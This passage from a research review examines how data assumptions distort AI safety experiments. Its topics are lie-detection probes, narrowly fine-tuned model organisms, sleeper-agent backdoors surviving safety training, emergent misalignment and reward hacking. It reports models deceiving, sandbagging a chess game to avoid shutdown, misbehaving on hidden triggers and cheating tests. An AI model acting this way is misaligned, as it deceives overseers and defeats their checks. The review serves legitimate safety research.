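as long as both kinds of lie face the same honest answers. Suppose a detector ranks prompted lies perfectly and can only guess about unprompted ones. With $w = 9.1\%$, its pooled AUROC would be about 0.95, and with $w = 4.2\%$ it would be 0.98. A detector that knew nothing about unprompted lies could therefore score about as well as the real one.

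In an appendix, the team separated prompted lies from unprompted ones. Because unprompted lies might occur in unusual situations, they compared each lie only with the truthful answer to the same prompt. The detector ranked prompted lies above their truthful counterparts in 90% to 100% of cases. For unprompted lies, two detectors did so in 61% and 54% of cases on the 8B model, and in 72% and 53% on the 70B model. At the threshold used in practice, the detector flagged 9% of the 8B model's unprompted lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

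Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle. In one example, a religious leader asks a logistics system whether donation shipments have been safe. The "truthful" and "deceptive" answers both praise the system, then admit that explosive devices passed through undetected. The detector gave them almost the same score, which seems reasonable.

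If many of the unprompted lies are like this, the low figures partly reflect doubtful labels. The pooled result still wouldn't be good evidence about spontaneous lying, because either the detector misses such lies or the test set contains too few clear ones to tell whether it does.

### Who wrote the lie

Example lies can differ in who wrote them as well as in whether anyone asked for them. Data is on-policy if the model under study generated it, and off-policy if a person or another model wrote it. A model may have different activations when it reads a ready-made lie than when it composes its own. An on-policy lie can still be prompted, as most of those in the last experiment were.

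On each model, the detector trained on the model's own answers scored higher on unprompted lies (61% and 72%) than the detector trained on ready-made answers. On-policy training therefore seems to help, but these scores are still well below the 90% or more for prompted lies.

Mixing the two sources can cause many false alarms. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on ready-made answers and applied it to the 8B model's own, it wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers at settings meant to catch nearly all lies. They found a similar effect when they changed the training dataset. At thresholds that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen, while detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen.

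Kirch and colleagues studied the same issue in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. They tested probes for eight kinds of model behaviour, and the performance of deception probes fell the most when the domain of the data changed. Al Zami and colleagues cite the work as evidence that probes perform worse when they are trained on text the model didn't write.

This suggested training on the model's own lies as a simple remedy. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They put models in 12 settings that encourage lying but mostly don't order it. For example, a chess model reads in its prompt that it will be shut down if its rating gets too high, then picks the worse of two moves. The team collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

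They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether an answer was a lie, using half of the lie types for training. AUROC on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the model without fine-tuning. More varied training data didn't help. The training transferred to lies that were similar on the surface. Training on denials of one ability helped with the chess games, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

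So training on the model's own lies wasn't enough. The study had no matching detector trained on other models' lies, so it doesn't show how much this training helped. The detectors were also fine-tuned language models, so the result applies to probes only indirectly. Differences between the prompts may again be a problem. In the published chess example, the honest player's prompt describes a strong chess engine and the liar's prompt threatens a shutdown, so a detector could learn to recognise the threat instead of the lie.

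The subject of a lie can also matter. On prompted lies about trivia, the probes and other non-reading detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. (Balanced accuracy averages the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly.) On models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, the team prompted ordinary models to hide a belief about the user's gender. An instruction-trained probe was near chance even without the fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning did cause its drop.

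### Whether the labelled lies are lies

All these scores depend on the labels being right, but researchers disagree about what a lie is. When the model playing a conspiracy theorist says that the Moon landing was staged, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts this as a lie because the default assistant disagrees, and because a user sees the same falsehood whatever the model's reasons. Cooney and colleagues would count it only if the model believes the landing was real while denying it. Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. That excludes a model that treats the exchange as fiction.

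Whether a probe appears to work can depend on whose view is used as the standard for the labels. A probe that scores 0.328 under the shared persona prompt is worse than chance at finding contradictions of the assistant's view. If the active persona's view is the right standard, the labels reverse and the same probe scores 0.672.

Smith and colleagues argue that much apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden makes its owner believe it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than a bluffing poker player. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

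Role-play also makes labels uncertain. In a scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents, and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it surrounded the lie with descriptions of ramrod posture and an unflinching gaze, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers. The question may itself have suggested a test, so these answers don't prove what the model assumed when it responded to the scenario.

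A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the team found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, whereas with the MASK roles, a request to stop role-playing nearly always worked. They conclude that Gemini probably came to believe it was Qwen. If a test set labelled Gemini's answer a lie, a detector that correctly classified it as honest would be marked wrong.

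Wrong labels limit what any detector can score. If a share $e$ of both the lies and the honest answers has the wrong label, a perfect detector has an AUROC of

$$(1-e)^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2e(1-e)=1-e .$$

In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, a second check with GPT-5 changed about 25% of the labels. At that error rate, a perfect detector would score 0.75, which is where scores on new lie types levelled off. The main experiments used the corrected labels, but GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on only about four in five of a small sample. Label errors could therefore explain some of the shortfall. Unless Qwen3-235B makes the same mistakes as the judge, they are unlikely to explain most of it, because simply asking that much larger model about its own lies gave scores of 0.98 to 0.99.

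The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised conceptual problems with lie detectors in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Al Zami and colleagues also cite them for finding that some probes responded to negation instead of truth. Training a probe on more varied statements can stop it from confusing "not" with "false", but doesn't establish what a model believes.

A probe that responds to something correlated with lying may still be good enough for some purposes. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one of several tools that help auditors find misbehaviour, from a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes. Such a probe can still fulfil the weak hope, but it can't support a claim such as "this model doesn't have that goal, with 95% probability".

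The strong hope requires test cases in which the model certainly holds the belief it denies. Researchers can look for that belief in the model's written reasoning, where current models often state their intentions. Smith and colleagues accept this method for now, but point out that it labels deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. A detector that responds only to written plans would then seem to detect deception in general. Cooney and colleagues verified their models' beliefs this way, and their best detector was a language model that read the same reasoning and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They attribute part of its success to the method of verification. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies already exposes the lie, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some existing method can expose.

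## Assuming that a narrow training set gives a realistic model

Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a chat model on a dataset in which every example concerns the same behaviour, which is called narrow fine-tuning. To plant the false belief that cakes should bake at 450 degrees, for example, they might generate 40,000 articles, advertisements and other documents that take the belief for granted. They can also fine-tune on sample conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour.

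Researchers can then test whether an interpretability method finds the planted behaviour. In a 2025 auditing game, four teams investigated a model that had secretly learned to exploit flaws in reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who later released a replica of that model, report that methods from the game informed audits of production models. A method that finds planted behaviour might also find behaviour that nobody planted, so it seemed reasonable to count such successes as progress. This assumes that narrow fine-tuning stores a behaviour in roughly the form that ordinary training would.

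### How narrow fine-tuning differs from ordinary training

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, give three main reasons to doubt that a narrow training set gives a realistic model. Most of a model's behaviour lies outside the narrow dataset, so training doesn't penalise odd changes to that behaviour. The planted topic can influence the model even when it is irrelevant. The planted behaviour may also disappear when the context changes slightly.

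Slocum noticed the salience problem while training models to believe false facts. The facts sometimes came up in conversations that had little to do with them, and two colleagues found traces of the facts in the activations before anyone had asked a relevant question. When Slocum and Cloud mixed generic text into the training data, the models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less salient.

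Their post lists six well-known studies whose results might not carry over to realistic training. It identifies salience as the problem with the auditing game, and fragility as the problem with a study of models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A co-author of the password study replied that a toy comparison had also found fine-tuned behaviour to be more fragile. The co-author's best guess was that recovering a hidden ability would take 2 to 10 times as many examples as the study had estimated.

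Cloud and Slocum also list reasons why narrow fine-tuning might be realistic enough. Customers of AI companies fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them. A future model that schemes might also have salient and fragile tendencies. One commenter thought that all training after pretraining is narrow, and another replied that researchers' datasets are narrower still.

### Reading the topic from unrelated text

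The two colleagues, Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, then tested their observation systematically. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they and others studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including 20 that had learned false facts and six that had been trained on harmful advice.

The team ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated this average into the words it most resembled. They also added it to the organism's activations while the organism answered unrelated requests. For an organism trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". With the difference added, an organism trained to love cats offered "a cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke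 about a barista and a quantum physicist.

An investigating agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could ask the models five questions. It identified the broad training objective of 30 of the 33 organisms (91%). An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions. The relative gap was wider for specific details, which the first agent got mostly right for 30% of organisms and the chat-only agent for 1%.

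Minder and colleagues took this more as a warning about the model organisms than as a success for the method. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. The team could also still read the narrow topic when they compared the organisms with the base model from before chat training, even though that comparison included all the changes from chat training.

They suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. A simple calculation shows why unrelated data should discourage this. Let $b$ be the size of a constant shift towards the topic, with 1 the best value on topical text and 0 the best on other text. Suppose there are $\rho$ unrelated examples for each topical one, and that a shift does $k$ times as much harm on unrelated text. The loss and its minimum are then

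$$L(b)=(1-b)^2+\rho k\,b^2,\qquad b^\star=\frac{1}{1+\rho k}.$$

Without unrelated data, $\rho=0$ and the model learns the full shift, no matter how harmful it would be elsewhere. If $k=10$, one unrelated example for every ten topical ones halves the shift, and equal numbers reduce it to 0.09 of its full size.

Two experiments fit this account. In the first, the team replaced an organism's activations along the trace with those of the original model. The organism's loss on the fine-tuning documents rose. On ordinary text, the loss fell for Qwen and Llama organisms, while the result for Gemma was unclear. In the second, the team added unrelated web text to the training data for false-fact organisms. One unrelated sample for every ten documents substantially weakened the trace, and at a 1:1 ratio the agent no longer reliably identified even the topic.

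At the lowest mixing ratio, the Llama organism's trace disappeared, but its belief in the false facts also weakened. The same trade-off was smaller in the other models. Some of the apparent gain in realism could therefore come from organisms that had learned less.

### One quirk, seven ways to train it

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity in *The Model Organism Lottery* by making organisms that showed a behaviour about equally often. They built 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts.

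The team used seven training methods. Three used only data about the quirk, in the form of conversations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers. Training on such pairs is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Three more mixed the same kinds of data 1:1 with unrelated material. The seventh repeated the preference stage of OLMo's normal post-training, with the quirk worked into part of the original data. This integrated method approximates how a quirk might arise if a developer's data happened to favour it.

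The researchers mainly used activation oracles to detect the quirks. These are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers gave the oracles activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and an investigator who didn't know the quirk then tried to identify it from the oracles' answers.

On average, the investigator succeeded in 41.1% of attempts on the trained organisms, but only 10.8% on those with integrated training. Integrated organisms also had the lowest or second-lowest scores in almost every comparison that used steering, which adds activation differences. The logit lens, which translates activations into words, was an exception because it worked comparatively well on the integrated Italian-food organism.

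The researchers then trained 96 students on the outputs of other models that showed the quirks. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher. The oracles' success rate was 16.3% for students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% for the organisms themselves. Among these students, the rate was 5.6% when the teacher had learned from preference pairs and 28.9% when it had learned from conversations. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original data has an unnatural style that makes the quirk easier to read, and that a student does not pick up this style because it learns from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers.

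Even the source of the examples mattered. The first submarine organisms learned from data that drew on existing sources. The team then trained other organisms on new synthetic data for the same quirk, so that they showed it about as often as the first ones did. These were generally harder to read, though how much harder varied with the training and reading methods. The team didn't identify which property of the data caused the difference.

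Chance probably explains little of this. Retraining the cake organisms with the data in three different orders changed the scores much less than changing the training method did. But the cake quirk was already hard to read, and the team didn't repeat this check with the other quirks.

Success at reading a narrowly trained organism is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the same quirk after normal training. The integrated organisms are the best evidence for this, because their data most resembles real post-training data. The students show that models can behave the same without being equally easy to read, but a low score doesn't by itself make a student realistic.

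### Does unrelated data hide a quirk?

Mixing in unrelated data had much less consistent effects in the new study. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, a 1:1 mixture made the quirk substantially harder to read in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Minder and colleagues had found large reductions with a tenth as much unrelated data.

Part of the conflict may come from differences in the strength of the behaviour. Minder and colleagues kept the number of topical documents fixed, so adding other text sometimes weakened the planted belief. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate to keep the behaviour equally strong, which may have restored some of the trace. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Minder and colleagues found clear reductions in the trace even in models whose beliefs weakened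 only a little.

The two teams also tested different things. The earlier mixing experiment covered only organisms trained on false-fact documents, and it measured readability with steering and words translated from activation differences. The later team's most comparable tool was the logit lens. Its scores were often too low to interpret, but the usable ones tended to suggest that mixed organisms were harder to read. The steering results were too sparse to be conclusive. The later team's unrelated chat data also contained many duplicates, so it was less varied than intended.

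So the original finding may well hold for document-trained organisms and activation differences, but diluting the data does not always make an organism a harder test.

### Organisms with other damage

Narrow training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they were trained from. Some have broken reasoning or repeat their training data unprompted.

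This damage can affect how well interpretability methods work on an organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 of the OLMo organisms. The logit lens worked better on organisms that had kept more of their original abilities, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between the lens's performance and the organism's general knowledge. Two cake organisms showed their quirk equally often, but one had begun to repeat itself in ordinary chat, and the logit lens revealed less about that organism's quirk.

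Narrow fine-tuning could bias a test of a method in either direction. It can leave an artificial trace that makes the method look too good, or damage the model enough to make the method look too weak. If the model is damaged, a method that fails on an easy model organism might still work on a real model.

Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions based on a patient's gender, age or race. Mixing in chat data made the model's written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. For instance, one chat dataset made the trained models use bullet points much more often. Even without chat data, the activations contained almost no readable traces of the training, so mixing had little to remove. The team advises against adding chat data routinely.

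They suggest training on preference pairs and then moving the weights part of the way back to the original model:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

In one model organism with an age bias, the bias appeared about as often at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$. Lower values of $q$ restored more medical accuracy and more natural reasoning, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too rare.

The link between damage and readability is only a correlation, and its direction depended on the bias. Organisms with the race bias were easier to read if they had kept more medical accuracy, while organisms with the gender bias were harder to read if they had kept more chat ability. The lottery results also don't establish what happens in large models with dangerous behaviour. Models with about a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a preference for Italian food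 gives a model no reason to hide anything. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find, but they tested integration only in the preference stage.

### Whether planted behaviours survive safety training

Researchers also use model organisms to learn how models behave, which raises similar problems. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. The paper became a standard reference for the claim that safety training might not remove deceptive behaviour.

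In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues replaced the simple, reliable cue with news headlines from after their models' training data ended. The models misbehaved when they saw these headlines, but they had to judge whether a headline was new, and they sometimes got this wrong.

Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed the behaviour from these models, although it worked poorly on models with simpler cues. A model waiting until nobody was testing it would probably have to rely on uncertain evidence such as dates, so this kind of cue is at least as plausible as a fixed one. At the scale of these experiments, changing the cue reversed the conclusion about whether fine-tuning works. But the models were much smaller than the largest sleeper agents, and the cue made less difference in the larger model that Price and colleagues tested. Redwood Research's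 *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* therefore limits the point to smaller models.

Researchers who rebuilt the sleeper agents from open Llama models found that whether the planted behaviour survives safety training also depends on the optimiser, the base model and whether the training data includes written reasoning. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the 2024 results. In one case, training a model to talk like a pirate stopped the planted behaviour, but it returned when they trained the model to speak normally again. A behaviour that stops appearing after safety training may therefore still be present in the weights.

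Results also conflict on how to make a behaviour last. In some experiments, planted behaviours were more persistent when researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small addition to the weights. However, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that behaviours planted with the two methods survived later harmless training about equally well. It also found, in a single run, that behaviour lasted longer if the model had an additional stage of training before fine-tuning. The planted behaviour there was desirable, so bad behaviour might respond differently.

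Fragile model organisms are a particular problem for testing safety methods. If almost any training removes the behaviour, the success of an elaborate method is weak evidence for that method. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, point out that an audit that uses fine-tuning may accidentally erase the deception it is supposed to measure. An auditor who sees the model become honest could conclude that the audit worked, when any fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

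### The same code for a different reason

Narrow training can also change behaviour far beyond its topic. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues tested whether learning to write insecure code is enough by itself to make a model broadly misaligned. They kept the code in the training set but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure examples for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. The resulting models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the answers imply bad intentions.

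The control models did learn to write insecure code, and *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they did so about as often as the original models. But their good behaviour depended on the test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added a teaching context to the questions, so that they resembled the training prompts. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this context, and almost never on the standard questions. For models trained on secure code, the rate stayed near zero in both cases.

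The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%, so the control still supports the claim that the reason for a request matters. It doesn't show that a harmless reason completely prevents broad misalignment.

Diluting the insecure code had a similar result. The team mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the trained model standard questions with and without instructions to format the answers like code.

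| Share of insecure code | Prompt | GPT-4o misaligned (%) | GPT-4.1 misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | Standard | below 0.4 | below 2.1 |
| 20% | Code-like | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90% | Code-like | 25.0 | 43.3 |

The models had learned to misbehave in contexts that resembled the insecure code, so a researcher who used only the standard questions would wrongly conclude that a little benign data solves the problem. Later training on benign data was more effective. After 10,000 helpful examples, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers to the code-like prompts were misaligned, still about ten times the rate on the standard questions.

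This suggests another way to interpret the earlier experiments on readable traces. Minder and colleagues looked for traces on unrelated text, where training on a mixed dataset makes the model less likely to represent the topic. Mixing may leave the trace intact in contexts that resemble the planted data. Such a model would be more realistic than one that represents cakes all the time, but the low scores would be partly due to testing on unrelated text.

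### Advice and code leave different traces

Many studies of emergent misalignment use model organisms trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All three datasets consist of questions from people seeking advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this format matters by rewriting data without changing its content. For example, one question about eligibility to donate blood became a function for the model to complete. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

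They also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaved more on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73. This is consistent with the conditional misalignment described above, although averaging prompts in groups makes the correlation look somewhat stronger.

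Format affects interpretability results too. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on different harmful datasets developed similar directions for misalignment in their activations. Li and colleagues reproduced this for OLMo models trained on medical and financial advice, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

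Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.28%. Misalignment therefore has a common direction across the advice datasets, but not across advice and code. A monitor or treatment based on that direction could make another misaligned model worse.

The same objection applies to the newer paper *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), which compared attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, in three model organisms. Three heads were among the five most important in every organism. Replacing the top five heads' contributions with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial organism, with smaller reductions in the others. But all three organisms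 were trained on advice-style data, and the final test used only nine prompts. We don't yet know whether models trained on insecure code rely on these heads.

### From toy cheating to real programming tasks

Developers rarely train models on deliberately bad medical advice, but they often reward them for passing tests. A model may then learn reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the intended task. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on simple, low-stakes examples of reward hacking. The models then cheated in new ways, and some became more broadly misaligned.

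A critic could object that real models learn to cheat through trial and error, not from examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, used reinforcement learning to train a model on real programming tasks where it could pass the tests by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other settings, so the broad effect doesn't depend on toy examples.

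Their main data was still concentrated because, to get a clean result, they trained only on tasks that allowed cheating. They studied mixtures separately. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the broader misalignment, much as the teaching requests did. Dubiński and colleagues warn that such instructions can again leave misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. In their trivia experiments, GPT-4.1 under the original instruction gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when trained on its own answers and 21.6% when trained on another model's.

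Attempts to reproduce the effect in other models have had mixed results. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* describes Olmo models that sometimes became severely misaligned, but not consistently across training runs. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that learned to cheat in particular contexts without becoming broadly misaligned. Prior information about the available cheats may be one reason for the difference. The Anthropic team first gave its models this information through synthetic documents or prompts, and the most misaligned Olmo models had also trained on such documents. If that preparation is necessary, the realistic experiment still depends partly on a narrow dataset that the researchers wrote.

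## Sensitivity analyses that expose data assumptions

A sensitivity analysis tests how far a conclusion changes when researchers vary an assumption behind it. Most of the hidden assumptions described so far came to light because someone changed the data, usually in one of six ways, and repeated the experiment. All six need a conclusion that a measurement could contradict, such as "the probe's AUROC is above 0.9", and researchers should write it down before they see the new results.

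### Vary one property until the verdict changes

This procedure works for any numerical property of the data, such as the correlation between two features or the share of wrong labels. Researchers choose a range that includes the value in their experiment and plausible values for the target setting. They repeat the experiment at several points in the range, with a few random seeds at each, and report the value at which the conclusion changes. Readers can compare that value with their own data, which they can't do with a statement that the result was "robust".

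Testing two settings is rarely enough for a sensitivity analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but 43% when some were common and others very rare. Three other autoencoder designs showed the opposite pattern, recovering almost none of the features when frequencies were equal and 7–9% when they were unequal. These results show that feature frequency matters, but not how unequal the frequencies must be before TopK starts to fail.

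If the verdict changes only once in the range, repeated halving can locate the change with few runs. After a run at each end, four more narrow it down to a sixteenth of the range. But the loss fell and then rose again in the sweep of leak sizes for compressed computation, so it's safer to start with evenly spaced values. Varying one property at a time misses any dependence that appears only when two properties change together.

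### Train at one setting, test at all of them

Researchers who train and test a new model at each setting learn only how well each model performs on the kind of data it was trained on. They can instead test every model at every setting. Five settings require five training runs and 25 tests, and the tests usually require little compute.

Some settings are harder for every model, so it is more useful to compare models on the same test data. The model trained at the test setting shows what score is achievable there. If another model does much worse, it has learned a different solution, even if both did equally well on data from their own training settings.

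This procedure detects only dependence on properties that differ between the settings. It separated the two solutions in the compressed computation experiments, but it could not have revealed the leak in the labels, because every network had the same leak.

### Break the link with a confounder, then reverse it

A method may have learned a confounder, a property that correlates with the label in the data. To test for this, researchers first build a dataset in which the suspected confounder is equally common under both labels, then one in which it correlates with the opposite label.

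Both steps are necessary. The invented probe that responded more to compliance than to truth still had an AUROC of 0.69 when compliance carried no information about truth. A probe that responded only to truth, but very noisily, could score the same. Reversing the link between compliance and truth distinguishes them, because only the first probe's AUROC then falls below 0.5.

Most of the work is writing and checking examples. Balancing three yes-or-no confounders against a yes-or-no label takes 16 groups, or 1,600 examples with 100 in each. The procedure misses confounders that nobody has named, and changing one confounder can introduce another. For example, a true answer that breaks the model's instructions also tends to be unlikely text.

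### Split the score by where the examples came from

One sensitivity analysis is to record who or what produced each example and under what instructions, then report a separate score for each group. Researchers should compare every group of lies with the same set of honest answers, or each lie with an honest answer to the same prompt.

A pooled score can even rank two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose 95% of the lies in a test set are prompted. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.99 on prompted lies and 0.50 on unprompted ones, while detector B has 0.95 and 0.80. The pooled scores are about 0.97 for A and 0.94 for B, although B is much better at detecting unprompted lies.

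Splitting the scores by group takes little work if the researchers kept records, but may be impossible otherwise. Scores for small groups are uncertain. For example, if a detector ranks 53% of 120 pairs correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 62%. A low score can also mean the group is harder or has worse labels.

### Rebuild the dataset by a second method

When a property is hard to express as a number, such as the style of a synthetic document, researchers can instead remake the whole dataset with a different method. They choose a measure of the behaviour, train on the new data until the model shows the behaviour as often as before, and repeat the original test. If the result changes, it depended on more than the behaviour. The matched model organisms with preferences for Italian food or submarines are an example of this approach.

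This usually takes the most work of the six procedures, because it needs new data and often several training runs to match the behaviour. It also doesn't identify which property of the data was responsible. If the same language model wrote both datasets, both could share a quirk of its style. Two models that show a behaviour equally often may also differ in other ways, such as how much general ability they lost in training.

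### Random labels and untrained networks

If a method succeeds on meaningless data, its success on real data isn't evidence that it has found meaning there. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applies this idea to probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

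A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on real tags.

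The control also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

Critics object to how the control task is built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the task is unlike natural language because it gives "love" only one tag, while in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels.

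Researchers can design a control to test for a confounder they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning help it answer directly. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe might predict well from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes had learned more than position, since all 50 in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

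A confounder in the data can produce high selectivity, which Barez and colleagues treat as a sign that the activations encode the target property. If compliance and truth were correlated in the data, a probe that detects compliance instead of truth would score well on the real labels and fail on random ones, so its selectivity would be high.

For sparse autoencoders, the equivalent control is a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues tested such networks and recommend them as a routine baseline. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or restricted how far training could move them. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. One version was only partly random, because its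 directions only needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points. Training could therefore determine up to $1-0.8^2=36\%$ of their squared length.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Changing one property at a time leaves the others at the researchers' original choices. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed changing them together. Researchers list the reasonable options for each choice about the data, form every combination of those options, drop the inconsistent ones, and repeat the analysis on the dataset that each remaining combination produces.

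They demonstrated this on a study that reported that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. Five choices, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, gave 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent. The published p-value was 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 resulting datasets gave a value below the usual 0.05 threshold.

For social attitudes, measured in a second survey, the result depended heavily on how the analysis classified women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant if it counted them as single, and never if it counted them as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. recommend rewording the question so that analysts don't have to make this choice, which they call deflating the multiverse. This would cut the 120 datasets for the first survey to 40.

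A specification curve displays a similar set of analyses in one graph. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, include only analyses that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. The graph sorts the estimates by size and marks which choices produced each one. A joint test then checks whether the whole set is stronger than one would expect if there were no effect. *Specification curve analysis* (2020), the published version, re-examined three findings and found one robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

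Later studies have found large disagreements within such grids. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) analysed one study in 3,072 ways. Only six analyses agreed with the original on all four outcomes, and about a third supported the opposite of at least one original claim. In one study re-examined in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 95% of analyses gave an effect in the published direction, but only 3% were also statistically significant. Researchers should therefore count reversed effects separately from those that lose statistical significance.

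These analyses all reuse existing data. In a toy experiment, each combination usually needs new data and a newly trained model, so its result also varies by chance. Researchers need several seeds per combination before they can call a difference a reversal.

### Sixteen runs and one hidden reversal

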